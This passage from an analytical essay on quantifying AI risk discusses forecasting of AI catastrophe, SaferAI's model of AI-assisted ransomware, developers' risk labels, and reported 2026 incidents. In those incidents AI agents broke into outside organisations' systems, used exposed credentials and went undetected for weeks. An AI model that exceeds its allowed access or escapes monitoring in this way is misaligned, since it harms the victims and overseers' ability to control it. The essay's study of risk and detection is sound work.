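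Better estimates would need a rule like the one astronomers use for asteroids. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can work out how often a catastrophic one should occur. AI systems also have small failures, but nobody has found a comparable rule that relates a chatbot's mistakes to the likelihood of a takeover.

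Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. In the tournament, the median cancelled out many individual errors, but nearly everyone underestimated AI progress, so the median did too. Carlsmith sees this danger in his own circle, since the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected for being concerned" about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a track record on ordinary questions may not reveal a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who each judge a different set of events. Both know every event's true probability, but one never says less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Reliably telling from their scores which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common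 scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of exaggerating rare risks is "empirically undetectable".

That goes too far, because much of the difficulty comes from giving the two forecasters different events, so that luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both judged the same events, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the first rule. It is even easier to test one forecaster directly. If she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, she is probably exaggerating, by the same arithmetic as the 298 years. Researchers could run this test with rare events such as coups or dam failures, but passing it would show only that she is good at judging those kinds of events.

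Some of the tournament's designers expected this difficulty. Before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A probability also depends on the argument behind it, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

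P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that, according to some argument, a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of the disaster if it is, the total chance of disaster is about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

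The correction matters much less for a middling estimate like Carlsmith's. Suppose there is an 80% chance that his six-step analysis is sound, and that otherwise the risk could be anything from zero to 40%. The total is then between 4% and 12%. The correction is therefore mostly a problem for people who are sure that the risk is tiny, though it would also lower an extremely high estimate.

The formula doesn't provide its own inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. So the final figure for a very unlikely catastrophe is largely a guess, however careful the original calculation was.

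### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use estimates of existential risk from AI to make policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory or a personal record of good forecasts. They argue that estimates for AI catastrophe are guesses that look like measurements, because there are no similar past cases, no theory like the one used to predict asteroid impacts and no way to check anyone's record on comparable events.

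They also suspect the guesses are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. A common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the high end of her range. They set aside possible reasons for underestimates because they think people who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers first.

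Their objection is partly political. A government that bans companies from releasing certain AI models places a real burden on people, and it owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept. A median forecast of 3% is not much of an explanation. Officials may also fail to interpret such numbers sensibly. When Lina Khan headed the US Federal Trade Commission, she put her own estimate of AI doom at 15% and considered this optimistic.

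Critics reply that ignorance doesn't favour either side. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay rightly asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their prediction has no better reference class than the ones they reject. They reasonably fall back on preferring policies that are worth having even if the risk is negligible, but as the same reader says, a policy should also make sense if the risk is high.

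Another reply is that governments can't avoid betting on the future, just as a safety team can't assign staff without ranking threats. Carlsmith gives numbers because he thinks phrases such as "significant risk" make it harder to see who disagrees about what. Similarly, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says he wants reference estimates so that people can say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters, and why.

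Sometimes the disagreement between forecasters doesn't affect a government's decision. Suppose a $1 billion safety programme would reduce the chance of extinction from AI by a thousandth of its current value. With 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% implies about 30,000 fewer expected deaths, at about $33,000 each. The experts' 3% implies 240,000 fewer, at about $4,000 each, so the programme is a bargain on either estimate.

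But the calculation depends on the thousandth, which is invented. A median estimate of extinction risk doesn't show how much a policy would change that risk, so someone has to estimate the change separately. With billions of lives at stake, almost any policy looks worthwhile if its supporters can assume a small benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly worry that this reasoning could justify drastic measures on very little evidence. The estimates are better suited to deciding whether to look into cheap precautions than to justifying a halt to AI development.

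Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but argues that analysts should express uncertainty in ways that don't require a single probability. The simplest way is to give a range. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%, and an official who sees that range is less likely to mistake 3% for a finding.

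### How precise a forecast should be

The best evidence for using precise probabilities comes from forecasts of world politics. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) studied nearly 890,000 forecasts from a tournament about events such as elections and wars. When they rounded each forecast into a few broad categories, like the verbal grades that intelligence analysts use, the forecasts became consistently less accurate. The forecasters' finer distinctions, such as that between 60% and 65%, contained real information rather than false precision.

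This result doesn't apply directly to unprecedented events. Friedman and colleagues had to know the outcomes to show that the extra detail was useful. Their forecasters also had news to follow and frequent feedback, while nobody has feedback on AI catastrophe. The difference between estimating the risk at 3% and at 4% may contain no information.

But rounding can still lose a lot of information when probabilities are small. "Remote chance", the British analysts' phrase for anything below 5%, would cover both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, although the experts' figure is about eight times as high. Rounding to the nearest whole per cent would be worse, because it turns 0.38% into zero. The second digit of 0.38% is probably meaningless, since changing the answer format can move people's estimates by far more than that. Rounding to "about 0.4%, or 1 in 250" removes that digit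 but keeps the rough size of the estimate, which might matter.

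## SaferAI's model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to put numbers on than an AI takeover, because criminals carry them out every day and some victims report what they lost. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much more harm attackers could do with AI's help. Their project, led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, replaces scores with quantities:

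expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

The formula gives a result in dollars per year. The team applied it to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to government spies who steal weapons designs. Each scenario covers a whole attack, from the break-in to the financial loss, whereas CVSS scores a single software flaw.

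SaferAI's model has no separate factor for detectability. An attacker who avoids notice is more likely to succeed at the other steps, so the team accounts for stealth when estimating those steps' chances of success. In some scenarios, it sets the chance of success at the "defence evasion" step to 100% to avoid counting the same skill twice.

### Small-business ransomware without AI

In one scenario, a gang of about ten criminals exploits a flaw in an internet-facing application to break into a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

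The team first estimated the harm such gangs would do without useful help from AI. It assumed that ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year and that 6.4% of these succeed. That gives 128 successful attacks a year, which cost $102 million in total at about $0.8 million each. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps, as in Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe, but security companies publish some data on these steps.

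Most of the estimated damage comes from recovery costs rather than ransoms. The team estimated that recovery costs a victim about $650,000. It put the average ransom at $550,000 but assumed that only 30% of victims pay, so ransoms add an average of $165,000 per attack.

As a check, the team calculated what the gangs would earn. Ten gangs would collect about $20 million a year in total. At the same rate per person, the roughly 3,000 people in the ransomware trade would collect about $600 million, which is reassuringly close to an outside estimate of $813 million in worldwide ransom payments in 2024. But the check covers only ransoms, which are a fifth of the harm. It would also miss errors that cancel out, such as overestimating the number of attempts by a factor of two and underestimating the chance of success by half.

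### From test scores to estimates

To estimate what AI changes, the team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, as measures of an AI system's hacking ability. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people reported for rewards. The team matched each input in the model to one of the benchmarks, then asked experts what that input's value would be if attackers had an AI that could do a certain task and every easier one.

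The benchmarks are a poor match for some of the quantities they are used to estimate. The team used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays, because its cryptography tasks give some idea of how well a gang could encrypt files. Murray and colleagues concede that the size of the ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a version of the Delphi method. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. For example, an expert might have guessed 15 gangs, with a range of 8 to 40 and 80% confidence. The experts wrote down their reasons, discussed them in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and then each made a second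 set of estimates alone.

Experts in the discussion raised obstacles unrelated to hacking skill. Many gangs use ransomware that belongs to a larger criminal group, and one such group, LockBit, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, which AI doesn't help them provide. Some experts also doubted that gangs would launch many more attacks even if they could, because this might attract attention.

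Each expert had to answer 50 questions, covering ten inputs at five levels of AI ability, so the team used human experts for only the small-business scenario, one of nine. Some answers look odd. One expert estimated an input at a third of its value without AI, and another gave the same answer at all five levels. Giving the same answer could be sensible if the expert thought the benchmark was irrelevant to the input, but it could also be a sign of fatigue.

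The team also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as people might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. Some experts therefore hardly adjusted their ranges, though they may still have been right, since the group's average could be wrong.

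### Simulating the total

The next step was to turn each expert's four numbers into a curve showing how likely they thought each value was. For probabilities, the team used beta distributions, which can't go below 0% or above 100%. For quantities such as the number of gangs, it used PERT distributions, whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results show the range of possible totals. The figures in the last two columns below come from 100,000 repetitions. They use a language model's estimates because the team gives the human experts' results for AI only as charts.

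| | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025: most common value (5th to 95th percentile) | With AI that can do all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65 million | $0.70 million ($0.28 million to $1.8 million) | $0.76 million ($0.38 million to $1.5 million) |
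| Total harm per year | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The chances and totals in the first column can't be compared directly with those in the other two, because the first column multiplies best guesses while the others give the peaks of lopsided distributions. When several uncertain numbers are multiplied, a few very large results pull the average up, and the most common result can be far below it. This mismatch makes it look as if the AI of late 2025 made gangs less likely to succeed and left the total unchanged. Multiplying the most common values for the individual steps gives a success rate of about 11% with late-2025 AI, rather than 1.6%, and a total of about $260 million, two and a half times the figure without AI. For the stronger AI, the same method gives a total of about $590 million, nearly six times the figure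 without AI.

The width of the range matters more than any of these figures. With late-2025 AI, the top of the range is nearly 200 times the bottom. The team's table lists the bottom to a hundredth of a cent, as $8,803,585.3608, though it could be wrong by a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues sensibly tell readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers.

### Language models in place of experts

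The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to play five security experts with different backgrounds. In the small-business scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%.

Multiplication makes such gaps much larger. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 91% too low. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total were far higher than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as high, and nobody knows which are closer to the truth.

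The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same model. Unlike the humans, they did not become less sure about more advanced AI. The range in the table spans a factor of 200 for late-2025 AI but only about 100 for the more capable AI.

The results for the other eight scenarios depend on the language model alone, although a cybersecurity expert checked its answers for implausible values. The best AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the one about amateur email fraud. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging.

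Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and spying by a leading state. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the fall came from the ranges the language model gave around its best guesses. For example, if the damage without AI is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $30 million, the PERT average is $6.5 million. If the language model's estimate with AI keeps the best guess of $2 million but narrows the range to between $1 million and $4 million, the average drops to $2.2 million, and AI seems to prevent two-thirds of the harm.

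The result for espionage also fits poorly with how spies were using AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation, published by Anthropic in November 2025, which found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a large espionage campaign. Spies are unlikely to give AI most of their work if it hinders them. However, this group may have been less skilled than the one in the scenario, and it might have stolen just as much without AI.

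Murray and colleagues think their results can still help people compare risks and set priorities. This is reasonable for the small-business scenario, where both the human and the language-model estimates showed AI increasing the harm. Comparing scenarios is riskier, since a difference may come from how the language model makes estimates.

### When the inputs are wrong together

The uncertainty in the total depends on whether the errors in the inputs are related. Suppose a total is the product of three inputs, each of which could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by a factor of about 6.7 (3 to the power of √3). If all three inputs are wrong in the same direction, the factor is 27 (3 × 3 × 3). With ten such inputs, the factor is about 32 if the errors are independent and 59,049 if they are all in the same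 direction.

Errors about AI probably do go the same way, because an expert who underestimates how fast AI is improving will underestimate its effect on every step of an attack. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Their paper, which Murray co-wrote, draws on a workshop with 22 experts. They add that ten inputs form 45 pairs, and someone has to judge how closely each pair is related or assume that it isn't. Most current models assume the inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified.

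SaferAI's model avoids part of this problem. The experts estimated each step assuming the previous one had succeeded, and all their estimates for a given result assume the same level of AI ability. The simulation also uses one expert's answers at a time. Suppose one expert expects 10 gangs with 100 attempts each, and another expects 40 gangs with 400 each. The total is either 1,000 or 16,000 attempts, and the average is 8,500. If the simulation mixed their answers, it would often get 4,000, which neither expert believes, and the average would fall to 6,250.

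But the computer still draws each input separately from that expert's curves, so an expert who is unsure about both the number of gangs and the number of attempts can't say that the two are likely to be high together. The true range could therefore be wider than the one in the table.

The model also leaves out how attackers and defenders respond to change. Suppose AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds. Crime then pays better, so gangs might make 50% more attempts, which would triple the harm. Companies might respond by investing in better backups and halve the damage per attack, leaving the harm at 1.5 times its original level. SaferAI's model assumes that defences stay the same, because its researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

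### Asking for the total directly

One critic of the project thinks it would be more accurate to show experts what an AI system can do and ask them how much harm it will cause in a year. Experts could then allow for the reactions of criminals and companies, even if they couldn't express those reactions in a formula. The critic also distrusts the agreement that narrow questions produce, because experts who agree about every input but disagree about the total must disagree with the formula, and the model doesn't show that disagreement.

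The researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that broad ones lead each expert to imagine a different event. The radiotherapy team in the section on failure mode and effects analysis had this problem even with something as simple as a wrongly marked target. Estimating the inputs separately also shows where the harm comes from. A company that learns only that AI will add $150 million to the cost of ransomware doesn't know whether to improve its backups or its defences against break-ins.

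This is a good reason to build a model, but it doesn't show that the model's total is right. The researchers accept that they haven't compared the two methods, and they hope to use direct estimates to correct the detailed ones. They could start by having one group of experts estimate next year's total ransomware losses and another estimate the inputs. The comparison would be imperfect, but the estimates could be checked against actual losses, which can't be done for Carlsmith's six steps.

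### A network that includes defences

In a proposal published in January 2026, Jackson and colleagues aim instead to determine when the risk from an AI system becomes intolerable, so that a company or government can act before the harm happens. They criticise AI developers for setting thresholds for intolerable risk by capability alone, with little connection to evidence about actual attacks.

The January proposal recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which facts affect which others. Each fact has a probability for every combination of states its direct causes can take. SaferAI's model is technically a Bayesian network too, but it mostly follows the steps of one attack. The proposal covers the wider situation, including defences, and uses phishing as its case study.

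An invented example shows how a network can handle related events. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a company's email filter is good and lets through 5% of phishing emails, and a 20% chance that it is bad and lets through 40%. Any one email then has a 12% chance of getting through. The chance that two emails both get through is 3.4%, higher than the 1.4% found by multiplying 12% by 12%, because both emails face the same filter. The network can also be updated with evidence. If one email gets through, the chance that the filter is bad rises from 20% to 67%.

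The drawback is that someone has to supply many more probabilities. An item with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 of them, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent gangs and defences that change in response to each other. For a threat with little data, the extra detail may only add more guesses. Participants in the 2026 workshop also worried that detailed models in general could give a false sense of accuracy.

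### What it would take to test the model

Insurers can test a model of flood damage by comparing its predictions with flood records. Jackson and colleagues explain in their workshop paper that this kind of backtesting is difficult even for ordinary cyberattacks because the records are poor. Victims often don't disclose attacks, and databases of software flaws don't normally record whether an attacker used AI.

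The sources also disagree about the damage. Among the figures that Murray and colleagues collected, one company put the average ransom payment at about $550,000 in early 2025, while another put it at $2.73 million in 2024. Part of the difference may be due to how quickly costs change. In one survey, the average cost of recovering from an attack fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025.

These swings make it hard to detect AI's effect. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures barely move, the model clearly needs a review. This test works for a tenfold increase, but a two-and-a-half-fold increase could go unnoticed in a year when recovery costs halve. The predicted range is also so wide that almost any outcome would fall inside it.

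Waiting will not necessarily make it easier to measure how much harm AI adds. SaferAI estimated the harm without AI mostly from data collected before criminals widely used it. As more attackers use AI, fewer attacks without it will be available for comparison. Researchers might then have to measure the difference in experiments.

Experiments could test parts of the model. Researchers could randomly assign novice hackers to work with or without an AI system, then compare their success at one step of an attack with the experts' estimates. This wouldn't show how many gangs will try the attack or what it will cost the victims. It also isn't practical for the most dangerous attackers, because no government will let its best spies take part.

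The workshop participants also suggested checking whether a model's conclusions stay the same when its inputs change. In SaferAI's formula, halving any one factor halves the total, so the total is equally sensitive to errors in every factor. The ranking of defenses may be more stable. If better backups prevent more harm than better email filters in two differently built models, a company can act on that ranking even if the models' dollar totals differ by a factor of ten. But both models could share a mistaken assumption, especially if they use the same experts or language model.

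It is also unclear whether the totals are too high or too low. The workshop paper suggests treating estimates like these as lower bounds, because any set of scenarios covers only some of the possible attacks. But SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI and that defenders don't improve, and both assumptions push the estimates up.

### When AI outgrows the benchmarks

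The model depends on benchmarks that AI systems were already mastering when the team built it. In May 2024, the language model GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks. By late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic tested it on. Once an AI system can do all the tasks, the model gives the same estimate for it and every better system. Systems released since late 2025 may already belong in the last column of the table or beyond it.

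The scores can mislead even before that point. When the team did its calculations, the best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. To turn this into a single level, the team added up the ranks to get 113, and found that the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105. It therefore treated the system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although the system had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The estimates for late-2025 AI are therefore about an imaginary system with different strengths from the real one.

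Harder tests would help for a while. The workshop participants favoured open-ended ones such as the cyber ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an AI attacks a simulated network. These resemble real attacks more closely than puzzles do, so experts would have to guess less. But every new test requires new estimates of how its results relate to the number of gangs, the number of attacks they attempt and the damage in dollars. Human experts take weeks or months to produce these estimates for a single scenario, and by then developers may have released a better AI.

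## Developers' risk levels and the AI agent break-ins of 2026

AI developers publish their own grades for new models because they release models faster than experts can estimate what each one will do. OpenAI grades what a model could do, and Anthropic describes in words how much risk a model poses. In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into the computers of real organisations, so some of these grades can be compared with what happened.

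### What the grades mean

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented ones. The *Preparedness Framework* defines harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

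Like a CVSS score, both levels describe what could happen if someone used the capability, without giving a probability. Two models that are both High in cybersecurity may pose very different risks if one has good safeguards and the other has none. The advantage of rating capability is that testers can check it before release, which they can't do for a 1% chance of catastrophe.

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development.

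Anthropic's ratings are closer to statements of risk. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that "sabotage risk" was "very low but not negligible". It defined sabotage risk as the risk that the model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and excluded threats in which people with harmful intent play a central role. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests, described no new alignment properties of concern. Anthropic had already rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, as very low.

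Risk labels such as "very low" have no numbers attached, and one label covers more than one level of risk, which is the range compression that Cox found in risk matrices. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, gives Anthropic's rating of that model as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Opus 4.6 was one of those earlier models and had the same label, although its risk was lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise rates the risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

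Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" in July to "low" in September, when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5. These labels don't show whether the risk had gone up by a tenth or by a factor of ten. Readers can also easily compare the wrong labels. In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that catastrophic risks from releasing Claude Opus 4.8 remained "low", but rated the same model's alignment risk as "very low". The two ratings are consistent because catastrophic risks cover more dangers, including chemical and biological weapons. But someone who compared the May "low" with the July "very low" might think the danger had fallen.

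The ratings also don't specify a time period or make clear whether they cover one model or everything the company has released. Suppose each release has a 0.5% chance of leading to a catastrophe, which many people would call very low. If the risks are independent, ten releases have a 4.9% chance of leading to at least one catastrophe.

### How people read the words

Climate scientists have the same problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to solve it by defining its phrases numerically, so "unlikely" means a chance below 33% and "very unlikely" a chance below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. Their answers differed significantly from the official definitions, even among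 people who had the definitions in front of them.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise in 24 countries in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. People generally gave numbers closer to 50% than the scientists intended, so they overestimated the probabilities meant for unlikely events. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their answers closer to the definitions.

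People can also interpret a phrase about likelihood differently depending on how bad the outcome is. In *Communicating Environmental Risks*, Harris and Corner (2011) found that readers gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described a severe event than when it described a neutral one. Two people who agree on what "very unlikely" means for a delayed train could therefore disagree about what it means for an AI catastrophe.

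None of these experiments used an AI developer's ratings. "Very low risk" is even vaguer than "very unlikely", because risk can include the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. Many people would call a 1% chance of rain very low, but would not call a 1% chance of human extinction a very low risk.

Anthropic could print a numerical range beside the word, as the climate results suggest. Nobody can measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, but the range can be wide enough to reflect that uncertainty and avoid false precision. Even "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 over the next year" would show whether Anthropic and a worried reader disagree about the risk or are just using words differently.

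### What the EU Code asks for

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can assess "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with weapons or loss of control. The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with some of the EU AI Act's obligations, as the Code's chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

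CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's risk estimation step as assessing the probability and severity of every systemic risk the developer identifies. Samwald and colleagues allow quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative estimates, and their examples include a matrix that pairs a probability of "unlikely" with an impact of "high". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* overstates the requirement when it claims that the estimates must quantify both probability and severity.

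A developer that follows the Code therefore has to separate probability from severity, which is an improvement on a single "very low", but it can still describe both in words that readers will interpret differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a response to rules like these, describes structured processes for identifying systemic risks and developing scenarios for how they might arise. With a good scenario, readers at least know which event the estimate is about.

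### When developers found out

The break-ins of 2026 test detectability better than they test the chance of catastrophe, because the dates show how long each one went unnoticed.

| Break-in | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Who noticed first | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 20 July, after an internal alert on 19 July | Hugging Face | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
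| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI, in a review of past activity | By 24 September |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | Late July, if not earlier | Unclear, though an outside tester alerted Anthropic | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | End of July | The outside tester | 18 September |

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort real warnings from noise, caught the intrusion. The company could tell that the attacker was an autonomous AI system but not whose it was.

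At first, OpenAI didn't know who was responsible for the attack either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI's first public account made its detection of the activity sound better than it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That is consistent with the alert of 19 July, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack by then. In its August technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios reported that those signals went back weeks (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

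The Medicare case took much longer to detect. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a government statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of past runs and had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the detection to 11 August, possibly because of time zones.

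OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency that runs the portal. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. Reports including Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) had made the incident public by 24 September, more than three months after it happened. The government believes the agent did not reach any personal data.

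The Google case, and at least some of Anthropic's, came from tests run by Irregular, a company that checks the security of AI systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the problem in late July. Anthropic disclosed the breaches by its models on 30 July (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

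Google informed the three companies but made no public announcement until the Wall Street Journal reported the breaches. Google considered disclosure unnecessary because the model had done no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the few leading developers not to report a lapse.

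Accounts differ on who detected the incidents. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* says Google detected them itself in July, while The Irish Times reports that Irregular told Google. This matters for a detectability score because a developer that finds its own incidents can expect to find the next one, while a developer that hears about them from someone else depends on others to look.

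The attack on Hugging Face was the last of the four break-ins to start but the first that anyone is known to have noticed. It prompted people to look for more cases. Irregular alerted Google after learning of the attack, and Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the earlier cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

### Scoring the delays

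A detectability score depends on how long the developer has to notice a break-in, as well as on these dates. All four cases count as detected if the deadline is six months. If it is one week from the start of the break-in, OpenAI missed it both times and Google missed it in all three of its breaches.

The score also depends on whose checks the rater considers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, so a rater might give the attack a detectability of 4 for the victim and 8 for the developer. Hospital staff disagreed about detectability even when they knew which checks to assume, and here the victim and the developer had completely different checks.

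New monitoring can also quickly make a score out of date. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches models in real time during tests, and that this allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than the 83 days between the Medicare access and OpenAI's email. But one quick report doesn't show that the new monitoring catches most incidents, since any it misses would go unreported.

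Later findings have mostly been further incidents. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had found a small number of other cases of its models using exposed credentials to enter accounts on outside services, but nothing as serious as the Hugging Face attack. Two weeks later it found the Medicare access. By the end of September, the Australian total was at least four government sites. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

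Australia now plans to make developers report such incidents immediately, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. This should shorten the gap between discovery and disclosure, which was 29 days in the Medicare case. It can't do much to shorten the 54 days before discovery, because the developer didn't yet know there was an incident to report.

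### What the developers had said beforehand

The 2026 break-ins support OpenAI's capability levels fairly well. The framework treats cybersecurity as a source of severe harm, and the Hugging Face attack confirmed that OpenAI's models could break into a real company's systems without human direction. OpenAI concluded that what had been "theoretical capabilities" applied in the real world.

The timing of the safeguards is worse, because a rule that applies at release gives little protection against a model that causes harm before then. At the High level, safeguards must be ready before release, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal tests, without the protections OpenAI uses for its public products. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

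The break-ins are harder to compare with Anthropic's "very low" rating, which was for the chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Nobody has linked a death to any of these incidents, so they don't contradict the rating. But they weaken any argument for it that depends on models in testing being unable to reach the outside world, or on their developer quickly noticing if they did.

Anthropic published the Opus 5 rating on 24 July, six days before it disclosed its own breaches. The public dates don't establish whether it knew about the breaches when it wrote the card. Either possibility gives readers a reason to be cautious about relying on the "very low" rating, but neither shows that the rating was wrong.

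Google doesn't consider its incidents misalignment, because Gemini stopped each time it realised the company was real. This is a fair defence of the model, but not of the test, which wasn't supposed to have internet access.

### What one event can show

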